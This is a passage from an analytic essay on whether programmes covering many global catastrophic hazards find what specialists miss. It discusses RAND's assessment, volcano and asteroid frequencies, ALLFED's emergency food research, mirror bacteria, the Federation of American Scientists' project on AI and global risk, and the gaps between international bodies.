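A long pause in AI development would have the same effect, and the people most worried about AI often want one. McAleese calculates that humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk from natural hazards, nuclear war and environmental damage. But he counts only the direct danger from climate change, and a pause also needs governments to keep their promises. To use invented numbers, climate-driven tension might raise the chance of a pause breaking down from 2% to 3% a year.

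| Length of pause | Chance it holds at 2% a year | Chance it holds at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 94% | 91% |
| 20 years | 67% | 54% |
| 50 years | 36% | 22% |

Political tension seriously damages a long pause in AI development, though it hardly affects a short one. Advocates of a long pause therefore have a practical reason to care about crop failures and migration, which can raise tension, even if they think the direct existential risk from climate change is tiny.

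### AI's effect on the climate

AI also affects climate risk. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and emissions rise when power companies burn fossil fuels to supply it. But AI can help forecast dangerous weather and search for better batteries or solar materials. The net effect depends on how fast demand for computing grows and where the power comes from. Any effect on temperature would build up over decades, so the objection about timing applies here too.

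A faster danger comes from using AI to run essential services. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that AI connects systems that used to be separate, so a fault in one can spread to others. If many countries relied on similar models to manage power grids and food supplies, one error could affect all of them at once. If that happened during a drought, governments would face both emergencies together.

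## Do programmes that cover every hazard find what specialists miss?

Programmes that cover many hazards have found some things that specialists missed, mostly by comparing hazards or by looking for remedies that would help after several kinds of disaster. They have been less successful at spotting new dangers. Governments have commissioned some of this work and taken advice from the people who do it, but there is little evidence that it has changed their decisions.

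### The American assessment

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to assess the risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years. They must also write a strategy for protecting civilians and test it in a national exercise.

They gave the assessment to RAND. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics, supervolcanoes and AI. The law names the first five and "emerging technologies". RAND took that term to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. Sundaram and Mani note that the criteria for choosing these hazards remain unclear.

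Willis and colleagues worked from published, unclassified research. For each hazard they considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and the loss of human capabilities such as health. They included the last three because a disaster that killed few people could still be catastrophic if it brought down governments. They decided not to put every hazard on one probability scale. Geologists can estimate how often super-eruptions happen, but published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to over 80%, and there is hardly any evidence on AI catastrophes.

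RAND treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, though it also considered that people might lose control of important decisions to machines. It marked AI risk as increasing over the next decade in one table, but wrote in the text that the trend was too uncertain to judge with confidence. Its options for prevention range from human oversight of risky decisions to a pause in AI development. The entry for AI under response and recovery is "not applicable", because nobody knows what form the disaster would take.

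The final chapter of RAND's assessment briefly discusses how hazards interact. Some of its examples are of little use. A very large asteroid might set off a supervolcano, but RAND estimates that one arrives only about once in 10 million years. Others matter more, such as a pandemic that leads to war, but Willis and colleagues did not estimate the strength of any of these links. RAND gave each hazard its own small team and assigned another to common themes, so the assessment is largely specialist work in one volume, much like the 2008 book.

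Congress passed the law before RAND wrote its assessment, so the law can't be a result of the findings. The assessment completed the first step the law requires. The strategy and the exercise are better tests of whether the assessment influenced anyone's plans.

### Volcanoes next to asteroids

Because RAND covered several hazards, it could list their frequencies side by side. The intervals in the table come from Willis and colleagues, and the chances per century follow from those intervals.

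| Event | Average interval | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 metres wide, devastating an area the size of a city | 100 years | 63% |
| Asteroid about 300 metres wide, devastating an area the size of a country | 100,000 years | 0.1% |
| Asteroid about 3 kilometres wide, devastating the whole world | 10 million years | 0.001% |
| Volcanic super-eruption | 15,000 years | 0.7% |

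Super-eruptions happen nearly 700 times as often as the largest of these impacts. NASA has an office for planetary defence and has tested one way of deflecting an asteroid, but Willis and colleagues found no organised international effort to monitor supervolcanoes. Asteroid specialists and volcanologists would have little reason to compare the two hazards, though each group would know the facts about its own.

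The difference in attention is partly justified, because a large asteroid impact might kill everyone and a super-eruption probably would not. People may also be able to deflect an asteroid, but RAND knew of no credible way to prevent an eruption. Warning, evacuation and food can still help even if no one can stop the eruption.

Smaller eruptions are more worrying because they are much more common. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, the volcanologist Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century at about one in six. The last eruption of that size was at Tambora, Indonesia, in 1815, and harvests failed in Europe and North America the following year. Cassidy and Mani called for better monitoring and preparation, but RAND still found large gaps in monitoring two years later.

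The Cambridge centre also has one of the best claims to having found something specialists missed. CSER's *Global systemic risk* lists among its contributions identifying "pinch points", places where critical infrastructure lies close to volcanoes. Researchers looking for global effects had usually studied enormous eruptions, but a moderate one beside a busy shipping strait, a bundle of undersea cables or a cluster of chip factories could disrupt trade everywhere. Iceland's fairly small eruption in 2010 grounded flights across much of Europe for days. Finding other such places required combining maps of volcanoes with maps of trade. Mani, who led that work, is a volcanologist by training, so the discovery came from a specialist whose employer studies global catastrophe.

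### Food after any disaster

Food research is the clearest case of a subject that the general field created. Scientists who modelled nuclear winter had long warned of famine, but they studied the climate. ALLFED, founded in 2017, asked how people could eat if harvests failed for any reason. Jehn and colleagues found that research on food security and resilience grew directly out of the general field's founding texts, while other fields tend to mention catastrophic risk as a side issue.

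ALLFED's researchers look for foods that need little sunlight or that people could produce quickly on a large scale. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024), they modelled seaweed farms in tropical seas and found that within 9 to 14 months the farms could supply the equivalent of up to 45% of human food demand, counting animal feed and biofuel. The main limit was how fast people could build the farms. Other candidates include sugar made from wood in converted paper mills. Nobody has tried any of this in a real catastrophe, and the models assume that enough industry and cooperation survive to build the farms and convert the mills.

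These foods would also help after a large eruption, and some would help after a crop disease, so a budget for any single hazard doesn't capture their full value. Even RAND's assessment divides the remedy in its table of options, which lists stockpiling food under nuclear war and "replacement resources to sustain populations" under supervolcanoes. But its text recommends favouring measures that help against several hazards, because they cost less overall and may work against unexpected hazards.

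ALLFED is short of money. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025) asked for $800,000 to avoid cutting half of its budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had provided most of ALLFED's money for years, told it at the end of 2024 to expect far less because the fund was shifting towards AI safety. Open Philanthropy had never given ALLFED a grant and had not directly said why. Readers of the appeal reported gifts of $100 to about $6,000. ALLFED UK (2024), a separate charity with the same aim, was inactive while it waited for funding.

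Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, agrees that AI safety should get more money in total. But he argues that the next dollar does about as much good in food resilience as in AI safety, partly because AI could cause a nuclear war, a pandemic or a cyberattack that cuts off food. If he is right, RAND was wrong to mark recovery from an AI disaster "not applicable", since people would need food regardless of what caused the disaster.

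He was asking for money, but the logarithmic model used earlier gives his argument some support. If $800,000 was about half of ALLFED's budget, the full budget was roughly $1.6 million. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2025 were about 220 times as large. If nobody else funded work like ALLFED's, AI work would have to be over 220 times as productive for the next dollar to do more good there. Governments and farmers do spend money on food reserves, though seldom to prepare for a worldwide loss of sunlight.

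ALLFED has had more access to governments than its size would suggest. Denkenberger reports that in 2024 it submitted 16 academic papers and helped the British and Argentine governments, among others, to prepare for catastrophic food shortages. He doesn't say that any of these governments has built a stockpile or a pilot plant as a result.

### The search for unfamiliar dangers

A horizon scan is an organised search for problems that few people have noticed. For a scan published in 2024, Dal Prá and colleagues asked 32 scientists to submit global issues they thought were escaping attention. They received 96 issues and narrowed them to the 15 that most of the group thought important.

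*What could go wrong?*, a literature review whose author took part, lists all 15. Three have AI in their titles and concern its effects on nuclear weapons, bioengineering and public trust in facts. Others are about weak governments, satellite collisions, the loss of trade hubs, and political radicalisation driven by environmental damage. None is about a superintelligent machine escaping control, presumably because that danger no longer counted as overlooked.

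Specialists already knew about most of these problems. Arms-control groups were working on AI in nuclear command, and in 2013 Baum and colleagues had analysed the sudden end of geoengineering. The scan contributed by bringing these problems to people outside each specialty. The UN General Assembly passed its resolution on AI in nuclear command a year later, but that followed years of work by diplomats and disarmament groups, so the scan probably had little influence on it.

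The scan's final list does not include mirror bacteria, a danger that 38 scientists warned about in *Science* in December 2024. Many of the molecules of life could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread among people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away and wanted researchers not to try.

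Most of the 38 were specialists in the relevant sciences, including two Nobel laureates. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. This is strong evidence that specialists can also spot new hazards, because an outsider would have struggled to judge whether such a cell was possible.

But no single specialty could have made the case. A synthetic biologist knows how to build a cell, an immunologist knows whether the immune system would detect it, and an ecologist knows whether it would survive outdoors. Biosecurity researchers also took part. The warning came from specialists who had a reason to talk to each other, and a department or fund devoted to one specialty doesn't automatically give them that reason.

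### AI and everything else

The Future of Life Institute argues in *AI Convergence* that policy experts have usually examined dangerous technologies one at a time, and that AI is unusually able to amplify the others. In September 2024 it gave the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by atomic scientists, $1.5 million for 18 months of work on AI's links with nuclear weapons, biology, cyberattacks and military autonomy (*FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus*, 2024).

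The think tank held workshops with more than 300 people and published a memo on each subject, which the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) lists. Its final report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), brings them together with a formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers who might do harm and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the damage if they do. The formula multiplies the three, and AI could raise all of them. If it raised each by 20%, to use an invented figure, risk would rise by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). A company that tests only how much its model helps an attacker would see the first 20% and miss the rest. The formula gives a good reason to look at all three factors, but nobody has reliable figures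 for AI to put into it.

The project's main finding is that AI risk belongs to no single field and comes from how AI tools interact with the institutions that use them. Its recommendations include better tests, tighter controls on access to models, human control of high-risk military uses, and public health plans for when prevention fails. Specialists had already proposed much of this separately. The project also put AI at the centre throughout, which suited a funder concerned with AI but left less room to study links between other hazards, such as the effect of a pandemic on the chance of nuclear war.

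The project attracted attention. It ended in May 2026 with a gala in Washington, where two senators from different parties were to receive awards, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). Another senator on the invitation list had introduced a bill to ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. But the awards and invitations recognised work the legislators had already done, so they don't show that anybody adopted the report's advice. The best evidence of an effect comes from a Federation staff member with a background in nuclear non-proliferation, who wrote that the project had shifted their attention from nuclear weapons alone to the connections between risks.

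### Separate bodies, side by side

International bodies mostly study the hazards separately, which can leave gaps where their subjects meet, even when each body is well designed. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, and in August 2025 it created a panel of 40 experts on AI. The nuclear panel studies what would happen after the weapons explode, and the AI panel covers only non-military uses. Both remits are sensible, and diplomats had reasons to keep a scientific study of AI away from arguments about weapons. But the remits leave AI in nuclear command, which could help to start a nuclear war, outside the main task of either panel.

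*What could go wrong?* describes a proposal by Boyd and Wilson that would deal with this. They want the UN to have a dedicated body for each major existential threat, plus one that coordinates across all of them.

National risk registers, governments' lists of possible emergencies, at least put the hazards in one document. Of the five countries compared in *What could go wrong?*, Switzerland had the widest coverage, including AI, pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Britain covered most of the same hazards, but not asteroids. The Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada covered fewer, though all five countries included climate change and pandemics. A register can show that a government has forgotten a hazard, but because it normally lists each hazard separately, it is less likely to show that two of them would strain the same hospitals or food supplies.

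The Doomsday Clock goes further and combines the hazards into one number. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets it each year to show how close humanity is to destroying itself, and in January 2026 moved it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The experts who set it discuss nuclear weapons, climate change, biology and AI together. Their 2026 statement also discussed mirror life, more than a year after the warning in *Science*. The clock is a good way to spread a specialist warning to a wider public, but a government can't tell from a four-second change which danger has grown or what to do about it.

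### No common scale and no owner

General programmes often compile different kinds of list. The 2023 briefing from the International Science Council and the UN's disaster office began with 302 hazards and examined which could escalate into a global catastrophe. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2024) surveyed experts about 40 risks. Sepasspour reviewed 31 books and seven reports to find the hazards they mention most often.

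| Programme | Considered | Selected | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Hazards named in the law | 6 | A hazard that also worsens others |
| Dal Prá and colleagues | 96 submitted issues | 15 | Combined with weapons, biology or disinformation |
| International Science Council | 302 hazards | 10 | A driver of risk, outside the ten |
| Joint Research Centre | 40 risks | 3 judged potentially existential | Not named among the three |
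| Sepasspour | 31 books and 7 reports | 8 | One of the eight hazards |

The three risks on the Joint Research Centre's list are environmental degradation, environmental disasters and humans losing power. The last might well involve AI, but the other two are environmental, whereas Ord put the existential risk from climate change at a hundredth of that from AI. Part of the difference comes from asking different people different questions, so a government can't simply average the lists. It could easily choose the list that suits its existing priorities.

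Lack of depth is another problem with these programmes. Leading specialists wrote the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report on five risks, and the point they all agreed on was that the world needs better global governance. That is probably true for all five risks, but it doesn't help anyone choose between, for example, a seed bank and a missile hotline. RAND's recommendations are more specific, though several call for further research, planning and international dialogue.

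Nobody in particular has to act on findings that apply to several hazards. Britain assigns a lead department to each risk on its register, so an official is responsible for pandemics. Responsibility is less clear for seaweed farms that might be useful after a war, an eruption or an asteroid strike. The American law names two officials, but other agencies are responsible for most of the work, and RAND concluded that risks on this scale need cooperation across the whole government. ALLFED has the same problem with donors, since a nuclear fund and a climate fund can each reasonably think that emergency food is another funder's responsibility.

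### Joint grants and shared staff

Joint grants are one way to keep specialists but give them reasons to work together. In the first round of a nuclear consortium that includes Carnegie Corporation of New York, eleven of the twelve projects had support from at least two donors. The consortium has since added the Global Challenges Foundation, which works on several hazards. The consortium also planned a second round and published data on its applicants and selection process. Because all the grants were for nuclear work, they show that donors can jointly fund work on one hazard, but not whether they could do the same for work on two.

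A second arrangement is to put specialist teams in one organisation. RAND now has a division that covers AI, biological threats, climate and strategic competition, with separate research centres inside it. There is a small sign that such contacts help. Willis and colleagues thanked Sella Nevo, who now directs the division's centre on AI and security, for connecting them with other researchers on catastrophic risk. At the Federation of American Scientists, the nuclear and AI teams both supported the report on converging risks. Coefficient Giving, a funder, has a similar arrangement, with one person heading both AI and biosecurity grants. Both budgets grew, but AI's progress would probably have raised them anyway.

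Liaison posts would be cheaper. A nuclear organisation could employ one person to follow AI safety research and bring its questions to AI laboratories, and an AI safety institute could do the reverse. Ten such posts at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would change what either side does.

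The temporary working group has produced the best result so far. The scientists who studied mirror bacteria stayed in their own fields and laboratories, and at least one of them abandoned a project because of what the group found. Their task was easier than most because the people who could create the danger took part and had not yet built anything. A similar group on AI in nuclear command would need officers who know the real systems and a government willing to let them talk.
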